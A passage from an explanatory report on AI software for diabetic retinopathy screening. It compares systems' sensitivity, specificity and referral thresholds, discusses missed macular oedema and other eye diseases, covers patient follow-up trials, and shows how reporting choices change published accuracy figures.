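At Thirona's own setting, a score above 2 means moderate or worse retinopathy. Poschkamp and colleagues looked for a better threshold with the Youden index:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

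The index is 0 for a test no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. The researchers calculated it for each possible threshold and chose the one where it was highest, a score of 1.02, as the boundary for moderate disease. They then set a still lower referral threshold of 0.1 by hand, to miss as little serious disease as possible, and named it the "Greifswald modification" after their university.

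In the table, the target condition is more-than-mild retinopathy, which the examination found in 313 patients. Some of the numbers were calculated from the published percentages.

| | IDx-DR | RetCAD, maker's threshold (2) | RetCAD, Youden threshold (1.02) | RetCAD, Greifswald threshold (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, patients with a result | 90.2% | 70.4% | 86.9% | 93.6% |
| Specificity, patients with a result | 83.0% | 93.9% | 82.7% | 69.1% |
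| Youden index | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Sensitivity if "no result" counts as a miss | 52.7% | 60.1% | 74.1% | 79.9% |
| Diseased patients wrongly cleared | 18 | about 80 | 35 | 15 to 17 |
| Of these, severe | 2 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Patients referred, including those without a result | 900 | 369 | 564 | 766 |

Of RetCAD's three settings, the Greifswald threshold misses the fewest patients but has the lowest Youden index. The index gives a percentage point of specificity the same weight as a point of sensitivity. About five of these patients were free of more-than-mild disease for every one who had it, so finding one more case raises the index only if it adds fewer than about five false alarms.

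Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1.02 found about 44 more cases and caused about 150 more false alarms, between three and four per extra case. Lowering it again to 0.1 found about 18 more cases and caused about 180 more false alarms, ten per extra case. A hospital that considers a missed case worse than ten unnecessary appointments should choose 0.1, even if another threshold has a higher index.

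The 52.7% sensitivity for IDx-DR applies only if the clinic does not refer patients without a result. If the clinic refers them all, as the researchers assumed when they counted referrals, IDx-DR misses only the 18 patients it wrongly cleared, and 94% of patients with the condition are referred to a specialist. But 571 of the 900 referrals would then be patients IDx-DR had not assessed. RetCAD at the Greifswald threshold misses about as many patients and refers 134 fewer.

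This advantage may shrink elsewhere. Poschkamp and colleagues chose the thresholds and measured their effects on the same patients, which usually overstates the benefit. Two-thirds of all eyes scored 0.1 or less, so many patients' scores are close to the Greifswald threshold. If a new camera or software version raised scores even slightly, referrals could rise sharply.

### Missed early disease and the next appointment

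DAIRET is the Italian version of Retmarker, one of the eight systems in the London comparison. *AI-Assisted Triage for Diabetic Retinopathy Integrated into Routine Diabetes Care* (Vassallo, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of it at a hospital in Lodi, where staff photograph patients without pupil-dilating drops during ordinary diabetes visits. The software labels each patient "suspected" or "not suspected". An ophthalmologist graded the same photographs without seeing the software's label.

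Of 1,051 patients, 185 had retinopathy, and DAIRET flagged 110 of them, a sensitivity of 59.5%. It flagged all 25 patients with moderate retinopathy, the only referable cases in the study, but missed 75 of the 160 with mild disease.

With only 25 cases of referable disease, the true sensitivity could be as low as 86.3%. Another 15 patients whom DAIRET had cleared lacked a complete grade from the ophthalmologist, and one referable case among them would lower the observed sensitivity to 96.2%. The study did not test DAIRET on severe or proliferative disease, because patients with known retinopathy were already under specialist care and none of the others had it. The ophthalmologist did not grade macular disease.

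The software flagged similar shares of people in London and Lodi, both among those with no visible disease and among those with mild retinopathy but no maculopathy. In London it missed about 3% of moderate to severe cases, so a larger study in Lodi would probably find some misses too.

Of the 271 patients whom DAIRET flagged, 25 (9.2%) had referable disease. Of the 161 flagged patients with no retinopathy, 22 had flaws in the photograph and 17 had bright reflections, mostly in young patients. Another 35 had a different abnormality that might need attention. The ophthalmologist recorded no explanation for half of the 161. DAIRET has no "unreadable" result and mostly flags poor photographs as "suspected", so some poor photographs that IDx-DR would report separately count here as false alarms.

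Vassallo and colleagues accept that DAIRET is unsuitable as a stand-alone test for early retinopathy. They argue that missing mild disease is tolerable because the treatment is better control of blood sugar and blood pressure, and because patients return for screening a year later, when the software should detect any disease that has become moderate.

That argument depends on patients coming back on time, and many do not. *Attendance in a national screening program for diabetic retinopathy* followed 205,970 people in Denmark between 2013 and 2018. Of these, 53.0% kept to their schedule, 35.5% came late by more than a third of the planned interval, and 11.5% came once and did not return, for no known reason. People with mild retinopathy were more likely to be late than those with none. Delay was associated with about twice the risk of progression to severe or proliferative disease.

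*Factors associated with non-attendance in the Irish national diabetic retinopathy screening programme* cites a London study with a similar pattern. The odds of referable retinopathy were 3.4 times as high in people who had missed one year of screening and 10.8 times as high in those who had missed two. People who skip appointments also tend to be in poorer health, so the delay is probably not the only cause.

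Patients at the Lodi diabetes clinic can have their eyes photographed when they come for other reasons, which is an advantage over a separate screening programme. But if DAIRET wrongly clears a patient, that patient does not learn of the early damage, and the clinic has no reason to follow them up more closely than anyone else after a missed visit. The case for tolerating missed mild disease therefore depends on how reliably the clinic recalls all its patients.

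### When doctors overrule the system

The University Hospital of Navarre, in Spain, developed its own screening system, NaIA-RD, after deciding that none of six commercial products suited its cameras and procedures. The system proposes a referral when it detects more-than-mild retinopathy or an unreadable photograph. Since July 2020, four family doctors there have seen the system's proposal before looking at the photographs and deciding whether to refer the patient. An ophthalmologist then reviews the photographs of everyone they refer.

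*Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence* (Pinto, Olazarán and colleagues, 2025) analysed 22,962 screenings up to the end of 2023. Doctors accepted 98% of the system's proposals not to refer but only 49% of its proposals to refer. If their decisions were the reference standard, about half of the system's proposed referrals would be false alarms.

To check this, the researchers took the 1,718 proposals that the doctors had overruled in 2020 and 2021, kept the 573 in which the doctor had recorded mild retinopathy, and drew a random sample of 328. An ophthalmologist graded the sample blind and judged 306 of the 328 patients (93%) referable, so in most of these cases the family doctor had been wrong to overrule the system.

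The researchers deliberately chose patients in whom the doctor had already seen some disease, so the 93% does not apply to all 1,718 disputes. If it holds for all 573 such patients, the doctors were wrong in at least 31% of the disputes. Nobody reviewed the other 1,145, so the true share could be anywhere from 31% to 98%.

"Referable" also covers unreadable photographs, and the published result does not separate those from disease. Image quality was unusually poor in 2021, when the system classed 20.9% of screenings as unreadable, compared with 12.2% in 2019 and 7% in 2023. The doctors responded by trying to read photographs they would earlier have rejected, while the system's standard stayed the same, so some of the disputes were probably about whether a photograph was good enough to read.

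A different ophthalmologist might also have given a different figure. In an earlier test on 489 eyes, Pinto and colleagues compared each of three ophthalmologists with the majority view of the other two. The ophthalmologists' sensitivities ranged from 78% to 93%.

#### The system's apparent misses

In 180 cases the doctor referred a patient whom NaIA-RD would have cleared, and nearly all of these were unnecessary referrals rather than disease the system had missed. The reviewing ophthalmologists found no retinopathy in 150 of them, mild disease in 12 and moderate disease in two. One record listed severe disease, but an ophthalmologist who rechecked it found no sign of it, and the researchers attributed it to a data error. Most of the remaining cases had unreadable photographs.

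Pinto and colleagues conclude that the system could safely do the first reading alone, since the doctors never found a sight-threatening case that it had missed. This is weak evidence, because the doctors themselves missed many cases. In a sample of 122 decisions from 2019, before they had the system's help, they referred only 13 of the 30 patients who needed referral, while the system flagged 28 of the same 30. Once the doctors could see the system's proposals, a negative one may also have made them look less carefully.

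In about 16,600 screenings, both the system and the doctor cleared the patient, and no specialist looked at the photographs. In the test on 489 eyes, the system missed about ten of the 135 that the ophthalmologists considered referable. Having an ophthalmologist review a random sample of the photographs from those 16,600 screenings would be a much better test of whether the software can work alone.

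#### Differences between the doctors

The four doctors read photographs from the same pool of patients but differed widely in how often they followed the system's referral proposals. The doctor who read the most, with 10,543 screenings, followed 23% of the proposals and referred 6.3% of patients. Another followed 87% and referred 29.2%. The reviewing ophthalmologists called in 3.8% of the first doctor's patients for an eye examination and 13.3% of the second's. About four in ten of the second doctor's additional referrals led to an examination.

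The programme as a whole became more selective after it introduced the system. Between 2018–2019 and 2022–2023, the share of patients referred fell by 13.3%, while the share called in for an examination rose from 3.1% to 4.7%. The software may not have caused all of this change, because the study had no control group and the pandemic fell between the two periods.

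## What a full eye examination finds that the systems do not look for

Developers build screening systems only to detect referable diabetic retinopathy in a few photographs. A full examination by an eye specialist usually includes an eyesight test, a measurement of the pressure inside the eye, and a look through widened pupils at the lens, the optic nerve and the retina out to its edge. The specialist sees the retina in three dimensions and can order an OCT scan if the macula looks swollen. A system can therefore correctly report no referable retinopathy in a person who still needs treatment for another condition, or for diabetic damage that the photographs do not show.

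### Swelling that a photograph does not show

*Improving the value of screening for diabetic macular oedema* explains that the fluid in a swollen macula is transparent, so graders and software have to rely on exudates and red lesions near the fovea. Many eyes with these signs have no swelling, and some swollen eyes are missed because they have none of the signs.

Wong, Tsang and colleagues (2017), in *Are we making good use of our public resources?*, measured the first problem in Hong Kong, which uses the English grading rules. They took OCT scans of 352 eyes graded R1M1 (mild retinopathy with maculopathy). Only 47 (13.4%) had a central macula at least 300 microns thick, while 151 (42.9%) met the looser standard of any OCT sign of oedema, such as a small pocket of fluid. Exudates were a better clue than haemorrhages, as 51.7% of eyes with exudates alone had an OCT sign of oedema, compared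 with 23.2% of eyes with haemorrhages alone.

Wong and colleagues prefer the stricter standard because the main drug trials enrolled only people with a thickened macula, so the benefit of treating people without thickening is uncertain. They report a "false-positive rate" of 86.6%, by which they mean the share of R1M1 eyes without thickening. They could not calculate the usual false-positive rate, which is 100% minus specificity, because they scanned nobody whose photographs looked clear.

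Most of the referable cases that the eight systems missed in the London comparison were R1M1. MONA, for example, cleared about 3,740 such visits. If the Hong Kong proportions applied, about 500 of those patients would have had a thickened central macula and about 1,600 would have had any OCT sign of oedema. The real numbers may be lower, since the cases that software misses are probably milder than average. Much of the difference between the systems' sensitivities in London may therefore come from people who were graded as having maculopathy but had no swelling.

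To count missed oedema, researchers have to scan everyone, including people with clear photographs. Krogh, Agledahl and colleagues did this for 300 patients at a hospital in Kirkenes (*Diabetic retinopathy screening in a high-latitude rural population of Northern Norway*, 2026). Human graders found signs of oedema in the photographs of 34 people, and OCT showed oedema in 37, but only 26 people were in both groups. Photograph grading therefore missed 11 people with oedema and wrongly suggested it in eight others.

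HealthDay's *Prevalence of diabetic macular edema varies by test* (2016) describes an American study that applied two published definitions of oedema to the same photographs of 246 eyes. Under the definition from the Multi-Ethnic Study of Atherosclerosis (MESA), 61.4% of the eyes had oedema, compared with 28.5% under the one from the National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). OCT found oedema in 21.1%.

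In *Deep learning to detect optical coherence tomography-derived diabetic macular edema*, Liu, Ali and colleagues (2022) trained a Google network on photographs labelled from OCT scans instead of from visible exudates. They tested it on 3,060 eyes from Australia, India and Thailand. The table compares its results with the human readings. Some of the figures are calculated from the published percentages.

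| Study | Who or what read the photographs | Oedema on OCT, missed | No oedema on OCT, flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krogh and colleagues, 300 people | Human graders | 30% | 3% |
| American study in HealthDay, 246 eyes | Human graders, MESA definition | about 27% | 58% |
| American study in HealthDay, 246 eyes | Human graders, NHANES definition | about 33% | 18% |
| Liu and colleagues, 3,060 eyes | Human experts | 30% | 41% |
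| Liu and colleagues, 3,060 eyes | Google's network | 19% | 20% |

False alarm rates vary widely, partly because the studies define oedema differently and examined different kinds of patient. Liu and colleagues counted only swelling that reached the centre of the macula, while Krogh and colleagues counted thickening anywhere in it. But human readers missed about three in ten cases in each study. In the American study, using the looser definition raised false alarms from 18% to 58% of healthy eyes and found only about three more of the 52 swollen ones. The swollen eyes that were still missed probably had nothing near the fovea for a grader to see.

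Google's network missed nearly one in five cases of swelling. Experts missed more, so a flat photograph apparently contains some information about swelling that they do not use.

Published accuracy for detecting oedema from photographs is often much higher than this. *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics* gives a pooled sensitivity of 92.6% and specificity of 91.1% for software that reads photographs, a little below the 95.9% and 97.9% for software that reads OCT. The most likely explanation is that in many of the photograph studies, experts decided who had oedema by looking for exudates in the same photographs. Software can match those labels very well without detecting any swelling. According to an article in Retina Today, a recent network with about 90% sensitivity probably relies on hard exudates.

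Many people whose swelling a system cannot detect still qualify for referral on other signs, as most apparently did in the IDx-DR trial. The people at risk of being wrongly cleared are those with swelling but few or no other signs.

### Adding an OCT scan

OCT can serve as a second test for people whose photographs look suspicious. Zhang, Ran and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial in Hong Kong, *An AI-Based OCT System to Detect Diabetic Macular Edema*. The 276 patients had been referred by the screening programme for possible oedema. In the control group, everyone went on to a specialist, as usual. In the other group, ophthalmologists used the photographic report and a software-produced OCT report to decide whom to refer.

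About 30% of the patients in each group had oedema. In the control group, 69.1% of referrals were for people without it, compared with 24.1% in the group with the OCT report. The OCT group had no missed cases, and the paper reports a sensitivity of 100% with a confidence interval of 100% to 100%. That interval is far too narrow, because with only about 41 cases of oedema in the group, the true sensitivity could be as low as 91%. The referral decisions also did not determine who saw a specialist, since every patient eventually saw one for ethical reasons.

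Adding a second test can save money by reducing referrals. Wong and colleagues estimate that a clinic visit in Hong Kong costs HK$600 and an additional OCT scan costs HK$50. Sending 1,000 people with R1M1 to a clinic would cost HK$600,000. Scanning them all and referring only those with a thickened macula would cost about HK$130,000, or about HK$307,000 if any OCT sign led to a referral. The HK$50 covers staff and a printout but apparently not the machine, so a clinic that had to buy one would save less.

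The three in ten people with oedema whose photographs raised no suspicion never get a second test. Finding them would mean scanning everyone who comes for screening. *Deep-learning model achieved high diagnostic performance for diabetic macular edema detection* (Cheng, 2026) reports that Nguyen and colleagues tried this in Vietnam with a deep-learning model.

The researchers used 8,031 OCT scans of 1,958 adults in Hong Kong, Singapore and the United States. They trained the model on three Hong Kong collections and tested it on the Singaporean and American scans. The training used federated learning, in which each institution trains a copy of the network on its own scans and shares only the resulting settings, so no patient's images leave the institution. A central program averages the settings and returns them for another round of training.

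The researchers then ran the model on 1,473 scans of 753 consecutive participants in a Vietnamese screening programme. Its sensitivity for oedema was 91.8% (86.8% to 94.4%) and its specificity was 93.1% (91.5% to 94.5%). It marked 64 cases as uncertain and left them to ophthalmologists. The summary gives an overall accuracy of 93.7%, which cannot come from the same results because accuracy must lie between sensitivity and specificity. The researchers may have included the uncertain cases in only one of the calculations.

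The model was less reliable at detecting whether the swelling involved the centre of the macula, where it threatens sight most. It recognised 85.6% of the central cases and wrongly classified 20.7% of the others as central. All the Vietnamese scans came from one model of OCT device, so results on other devices could differ.

About 5.5% of people with diabetes have macular oedema on OCT, according to Ophthalmology 360's *More than 5% of people with diabetes have diabetic macular edema*. In 1,000 such people, the Vietnamese model would find about 50 of the 55 cases and flag about 66 people without oedema. Photographs read as accurately as in Norway would find about 39 cases and flag about 28 people without it. Scanning everyone would find perhaps 11 more cases per 1,000 people, but would require 1,000 scans and produce about 38 more false alarms.

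Whether that is worthwhile depends on the price of the machines and on how many of the 11 need treatment now. Jukić, Pavan and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*, consider mass OCT screening impractical because of its cost and the skill it requires. They favour photographs for everyone and OCT for those whose photographs are positive. That is a sensible use of scarce scanners, but cases that the photographs miss would still go undetected.

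### The retina beyond the frame

A single 45-degree photograph covers about 15% of the retina's surface, according to Yang and colleagues. The seven standard ETDRS fields cover about 30%. An ultra-widefield camera can take in up to 200 degrees at once and covers about 82%. Recent studies with these cameras found more than half of all diabetic lesions outside the seven standard fields.

Seeing peripheral lesions changes the grade in a minority of eyes. In *Comparison of diabetic retinopathy severity grading on ETDRS 7-field versus ultrawide-field assessment*, graders who considered the whole retina chose a higher grade in 2.4% of eyes on the five-step international scale and in 5.6% on the detailed ETDRS scale. Earlier studies found a change in 8% to 15% of eyes, and an American research network found that peripheral lesions suggested a more severe grade in 11%, according to *Ultrawide Field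 Imaging in Diabetic Retinopathy*.

The researchers who reported the low figures suggest that fewer of their patients had mainly peripheral disease. This can explain only part of the gap, because 31% of their patients had it, compared with 30% to 40% in other studies.

Not every change of grade would affect a referral. An eye regraded from moderate to severe would have gone to a specialist anyway. Many of the changes were probably small, since the finer scale recorded more than twice as many as the coarser one. The worrying cases are eyes whose new vessels lie only in the periphery, and the study with the low figures found some of these.

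All these comparisons use the seven standard fields as their baseline. Those fields show about twice as much retina as one screening photograph, so a screening system probably misses more disease than the comparisons show. The American trials counted some of this missed disease because their reference photographs were wider, but they did not count disease outside those photographs.

Peripheral lesions may matter more for predicting progression than for grading current disease. Over four years, 34% of eyes with mainly peripheral lesions worsened by two or more severity steps, compared with 11% of other eyes, and 25% developed proliferative disease, compared with 6%. Results from a system that reads only central photographs can't identify patients who should return sooner because of these lesions. Wider-angle cameras are an obvious remedy, and the Norwegian hospital already screens with a 133-degree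 model, but developers would have to retest their software on the new pictures.

### Glaucoma, macular degeneration and other eye diseases

People with diabetes get other eye diseases too. Glaucoma gradually damages the optic nerve, often without symptoms until much of the field of vision is lost. Age-related macular degeneration destroys central sight. Either can be present in an eye with no diabetic damage, so a patient can correctly test negative for retinopathy and go home with the other disease undiagnosed.

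Studies rarely report other diseases separately for people whom a system has cleared, but results from an American programme that used human readers allow an estimate. *Implementation and sustainment of a statewide telemedicine diabetic retinopathy screening network* describes 10,540 adequate examinations at clinics for people with limited access to care. Readers found diabetic eye disease in 2,319, signs of another condition in 1,213 and nothing abnormal in 7,008. These counts add up to the total, so the 1,213 must not have shown diabetic eye disease. A perfect retinopathy system would therefore have cleared 8,221 examinations, of which 14.8% showed signs of another condition.

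The readers suspected macular degeneration in 530 examinations and saw signs of glaucoma in 268. Blocked vessels, scars in the macula and membranes on the retina's surface were rarer, each at about 0.5% to 0.6% of examinations. These are suspicions based on photographs, and a full examination would probably have ruled out many of them.

Other programmes report very different totals, depending on what their graders record. *Ocular biomarkers* cites rates of 0.5% to 18% for macular degeneration, 0.7% to 2.2% for blocked retinal veins, and 14% to 21% for drusen, the yellow deposits that can precede macular degeneration. A programme that counts all drusen will seem to find far more disease than one that counts only what a doctor would treat.

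#### Findings that trigger a referral by accident

Some of these patients would reach a specialist anyway, because their disease looks like diabetic retinopathy. *A multi-centre prospective evaluation of THEIA™ to detect diabetic retinopathy* reports that THEIA, a system tested in New Zealand's screening programme, flagged three patients with a serious vein blockage as having significant retinopathy. The referrals were useful even though the diagnosis was wrong. In *AI in the Shadows*, a study of 98 cancer patients, the Medios AI system reported diabetic retinopathy in ten people, eight of whom had retinal damage from leukaemia.

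When a system refers a patient who has an eye disease other than diabetic retinopathy, the referral can count as a false alarm in accuracy figures, as some of DAIRET's did in Lodi, although the patient may benefit from the appointment. A programme cannot rely on such referrals to find other diseases, because they depend on bleeding or pale spots, which early glaucoma usually does not cause.

#### Which systems can report other diseases

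According to *Current Trends in AI and Eye Disease Diagnostics*, LumineticsCore, EyeArt and AEYE-DS are authorised in the United States to detect more-than-mild retinopathy and macular oedema. These three systems and iPredict-DR do not give results for glaucoma or macular degeneration. THEIA cannot reliably identify either disease.

Some systems look for several diseases at once, with uneven results. *Validation of an autonomous artificial intelligence–based diagnostic system for holistic maculopathy screening* describes a test on 5,918 photographs from workplace health checks. Sensitivity was 93.8% for macular degeneration and 81.1% for diabetic retinopathy but only 53.6% for glaucoma. A photograph shows the hollow that glaucoma leaves in the optic disc, but healthy discs vary a great deal in shape, and a photograph does not measure eye pressure or the field of vision.

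A Massachusetts hospital group that has put AI cameras in 20 clinics now wants to measure eye pressure during the same visit (Bonavitacola, 2026, in *AAO 2026*). It is also testing virtual-reality headsets that check the field of vision, to limit false-positive referrals to specialist clinics. Adding these tests seems more promising for detecting glaucoma than further training on photographs alone.

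The workplace system detected 86.7% of naevi, pigmented spots that are usually harmless but occasionally turn into melanomas. That figure does not show how well the system would detect melanomas, which are much rarer.

A retinal detachment often begins near the edge of the retina, outside the area covered by a central photograph. It typically causes flashes, floaters or a shadow in the field of vision, and a person with these symptoms needs an urgent examination regardless of the screening result.

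Cataract is a partial exception, because a dense one usually makes the result unreadable and leads to a referral. A milder cataract can let through enough light for a clear result but still impair sight.

### What human graders notice, and what specialists miss

Human screening graders work from the same flat photographs as the software, so they also have difficulty detecting swelling and see only part of the retina. But they can record a suspicious optic disc or a patch of macular degeneration, and graders in Auckland's programme do this systematically. An analysis of the programme's records, cited in the THEIA study, concluded that only severe hypertensive retinopathy, vein blockage and macular degeneration were important enough to justify a deliberate search. By that standard, software that detected these three conditions would find most of what a programme misses when nobody checks the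 photographs the software clears.

English graders also see the patient's eyesight result, and in London, adding it to the software's result helped find some maculopathy that the software had missed. In the Norwegian study, nine eyes had a corrected visual acuity of 0.5 (6/12) or worse. None had signs of oedema in the photographs, but one had oedema on OCT. Most of the others had cataracts. An eyesight test is therefore a cheap way to find people who need an examination, though usually for something other than diabetic damage.

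Ophthalmologists often miss diabetic lesions during an ordinary examination. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* compares EyeArt with ophthalmologists who examined the same patients through dilated pupils, using the reading centre's grades as the reference for both. General ophthalmologists identified 35 of 170 eyes with more-than-mild retinopathy (20.6%), while EyeArt identified 164. Retina specialists did better, identifying 22 of 37 such eyes, but EyeArt identified 36. The doctors raised almost no false alarms, whereas EyeArt wrongly flagged 12% to 14% of the eyes without the condition.

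The general ophthalmologists' figure probably overstates the harm, because a doctor who sees a single small haemorrhage may reasonably decide that it changes nothing and write down "mild". The study also does not show that they missed dangerous disease. The software may still detect a few diabetic lesions more reliably than these doctors do, but a person needs a full examination to find out whether their eyes are healthy.

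### From a positive result to an appointment

Finding retinopathy prevents blindness only if the patient attends an appointment and gets treatment. Many do not, especially where the hospital is far away and the result arrives weeks after the photograph. In 2026, Cleland, Bascaran and colleagues published a randomised trial from Tanzania that tested whether an immediate result helps.

The trial included 2,378 people at 24 hospitals, according to the International Centre for Eye Health's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs*. Software read the photographs of half of them, who received the result and face-to-face counselling on the spot. The other half had the usual service, in which a health worker at another hospital read the photographs. They received their result and counselling by phone, typically after two to four weeks, according to the trial's published plan, *Artificial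 intelligence-supported diabetic retinopathy screening in Tanzania*.

Among people with referable retinopathy, 35.9% of the software group attended a specialist clinic within eight weeks, compared with 18.2% of the usual-care group. That is about one extra attendance for every six such people. False alarms could not inflate the software's result because the outcome counted only people who truly had referable disease.

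Patients who attended did so after an average of 10.9 days in the software group and 36.9 days in the usual-care group. Most of that difference is probably due to the wait for the result. If usual-care patients got their phone call after two to four weeks, they took roughly 9 to 23 more days to attend. The eight-week limit also favoured the software group, because usual-care patients had only about four to six weeks left once they knew they needed an appointment. Some may have attended after the limit, which would narrow the gap in attendance.

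The trial tested software, a quick result and in-person counselling together. A trained grader in the clinic who gave the result immediately might have achieved the same, but Tanzania lacks such graders.

An earlier trial in Rwanda, described by Ansari and colleagues, better isolates the effect of speed. Its researchers used software to read the photographs of 827 people, then randomly assigned the 275 it flagged to hear the result immediately or wait for a human grader. Attendance was 51.5% with the immediate result and 39.6% with the delayed one. The difference is smaller than in Tanzania and only just statistically significant (p = 0.048), but it is in the same direction.

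In Tanzania, 64% of people with referable disease had not reached a specialist within eight weeks, even with the software. A more sensitive system would not have helped them. Cheaper transport, more clinics or a reminder call might help more than a few extra percentage points of accuracy.

### An additional check or a substitute for the examination

The main objection to automated screening here is that it may falsely reassure patients. A patient told that the eye test was clear may not realise that it covered only one disease, and may skip an examination that would have found glaucoma. The risk is greatest when a doctor's surgery relies on the software alone, since the patient may never meet anyone who knows what the test left out. How often patients misunderstand the result in this way is uncertain, because accuracy trials do not normally follow people after a negative result.

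Supporters reply that most of these patients would not have had a full examination anyway. Jukić and colleagues report that in many regions, fewer than a third of people with diabetes have a dilated eye examination each year. *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*, in Retinal Physician, notes that about 80% of people with diabetes live in low- and middle-income countries, where systematic screening is often limited or absent. Even in Massachusetts, 88% of patients with diabetes had missed their annual examination, according to the ophthalmologist who presented the 20-clinic project. The cameras there have produced about 4,000 examinations, of which 72% gave a result and 18% were positive.

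Both arguments can be correct because they concern different people. Suppose 1,000 people have the same rates of disease as patients in the American safety-net programme, and 300 of them would see a specialist this year without prompting. The other 700 include about 50 with moderate or worse retinopathy. A system with 87% sensitivity would flag about 43 of those 50 if all 700 people had readable photographs. If the 300 relied on the software instead of seeing a specialist, about eight people with signs of glaucoma and 15 with suspected macular degeneration would lose the chance of a diagnosis that year.

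Photographing the 700 is clearly worthwhile, and the 300 can avoid the loss by keeping their appointments. But the benefit shrinks quickly when follow-up is poor. At the attendance rate of the Tanzanian software group, only about 15 of the 43 would see a specialist within eight weeks.

Recent editions of the American Diabetes Association's *Standards of Care in Diabetes* accept retinal photography with remote readers or FDA-authorised software for screening, provided that the programme can promptly refer people who need a comprehensive eye examination, but say that photographs do not replace that examination. The American Academy of Ophthalmology advises a dilated examination every year, starting at diagnosis for people with type 2 diabetes and five years after diagnosis for people with type 1. A clinic that follows this advice would use the camera to reach patients who have missed their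 examination, and would still try to book a full examination for those with a clear result.

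## Why the same system can be reported as more or less accurate

An accuracy figure depends on the software, the patients and what the researchers decide to count, so two careful teams could test the same system on the same people and publish quite different results.

### Unreadable photographs

Suppose 1,000 people attend screening and 100 of them have referable disease. The system cannot read the photographs of 150 people, 30 of whom have the disease. Of the 850 people it can assess, 70 have the disease and 780 do not. It correctly flags 63 of the 70 and wrongly flags 78 of the 780. Researchers can handle the 150 missing results in three ways when calculating accuracy.

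| | Leave them out | Count them as referred | Count them as cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 63 of 70 (90%) | 93 of 100 (93%) | 63 of 100 (63%) |
| Specificity | 702 of 780 (90%) | 702 of 900 (78%) | 822 of 900 (91%) |
| Positive predictive value | 63 of 141 (45%) | 93 of 291 (32%) | 63 of 141 (45%) |

A clinic will get the figures in the middle column if it refers everyone without a result, and those in the right-hand column if it sends them home without follow-up. The left-hand column measures how well the software reads the photographs it accepts. This is useful to its developers but doesn't match any clinic's experience, because it leaves out the other 150 people who came to be screened. The headline figures from the IDx-DR trial and the Indian check on ARDA were of this kind, while the London comparison counted a system's failure to read the photographs as a flag.

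Pairing figures from different columns is misleading. For example, a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 90% would together describe a clinic that refers people with unreadable photographs only if they have the disease.

In the example, disease is more common among people with unreadable photographs (20%) than among the rest (8%). The same was true in part of EyeArt's American trial. *Artificial Intelligence Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy* covers 999 eyes that had a reference grade. EyeArt could not read 26 of them, and the published totals imply that 11 of those 26 (42%) had more-than-mild retinopathy, compared with 20% of the eyes it could read.

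Excluding even a few patients can matter if they include the most urgent ones. *Automated diabetic retinopathy detection in smartphone-based fundus photography using artificial intelligence* reports results for 296 of 301 patients. The other five had unreadable photographs because of cataract, harmless specks in the gel that fills the eye, or bleeding into that gel. Such bleeding may come from new vessels, so these patients may need treatment quickly.

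Some researchers exclude difficult eyes before the test begins. *Diagnostic Accuracy and Real-Life Advantages of the MONA.health Artificial Intelligence Software* left out people with mature cataracts, bleeding inside the eye, other retinal diseases or "poor cooperation", and it widened the pupils of everyone who took part. A hospital study from Seoul, *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, discarded poor photographs while building its collection. At Karlsburg, Hunfeld and colleagues excluded only people who declined to take part, which is one reason so many of their patients had no result.

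### The 52 patients missing from the Brussels figures

Berrada, Crenier and colleagues (2026) tested a screening system in the endocrinology clinic of Erasmus Hospital in Brussels, where staff took photographs without pupil-widening drops. They report a sensitivity of 88.9% and a specificity of 98.7% for referable retinopathy. They screened 405 adults, but the main analysis covers only 353. Anderson (2026) reports in *AI system shows high accuracy for diabetic retinopathy screening* that the other 52 had missing or ungradable images.

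If those 52 people had referable disease as often as the rest, counting them as referred would lower specificity to about 86%. Counting them as cleared would lower sensitivity to about 77%, or lower if disease was more common among them. Some of the 52 may have no result because they were never photographed, not because the software failed, but the clinic would still have no result for them.

The published percentages can also be used to estimate how many errors the system made. If fewer than a third of the 353 patients had referable disease, the percentages fit only totals of 36, 45 or 54 people with it. The system therefore probably missed four to six people with referable disease and wrongly flagged four without it. If the total was 45, the true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 76% to 96%.

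The system raised so few false alarms that roughly nine in ten of the people it flagged had referable disease. If the clinic also referred the 52 people without a result, only about half of the people it referred would have the disease.

Anderson reports that the system flagged all three patients with vision-threatening retinopathy, but that result is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 29%. Anderson also quotes the researchers' view that performance exceeded regulatory benchmarks. The FDA sets no minimum, and the companies' targets differ. A sensitivity of 88.9% is above the 85% endpoint in the IDx-DR trial but below the 90% that Physics World gives as the target for EyeArt.

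The high specificity applies only to retinopathy. The clinic referred 23.5% of patients for newly detected eye abnormalities, and diabetic retinopathy accounted for 15.7% of those referrals.

### One set of results, two target conditions

Researchers can score the same "refer" and "do not refer" results against any retinopathy or only against referable disease. The table shows both scores for three systems. The EyeArt figures are calculated from the London counts. *Diagnostic performance of deep-learning-based screening methods for diabetic retinopathy in primary care* gives the figures for the smartphone system, which Natarajan and colleagues tested in 2019.

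| | Sensitivity, any retinopathy | Sensitivity, referable | Specificity, any retinopathy | Specificity, referable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIRET, Lodi | 59.5% | 100% | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| EyeArt, London | 90% | 98% | 74% | 60% |
| Smartphone system, 2019 | 85.2% | 100% | 92% | 88.4% |

In each case, the narrower target raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. At Lodi, DAIRET flagged 85 people with mild retinopathy. When the target changes from any retinopathy to referable disease, these correct detections become false alarms, and the number of false alarms rises from 161 to 246. The 75 mild cases that DAIRET missed no longer count as errors.

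The meaning of "referable" may differ between papers. Jena and Rayguru (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, use the word for every grade from mild upwards, so a single microaneurysm makes an eye referable. In most of the trials covered so far, that eye would have been classed as negative.

News reports often give only "accuracy", the share of all results that were correct. AOP's *Using AI to screen for diabetic retinopathy in Australia* (2025), a news item from a British optometrists' association, gives 93% among 863 participants. HealthDay's conference report *ENDO* gives more than 99% for another model.

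An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of patients had the disease. Vassallo and colleagues report that DAIRET was 76.6% accurate for referable disease. Only 25 of the 1,051 patients at Lodi had referable disease, so a program that classified every patient as free of it would have been 97.6% accurate.

### Counting photographs, eyes or people

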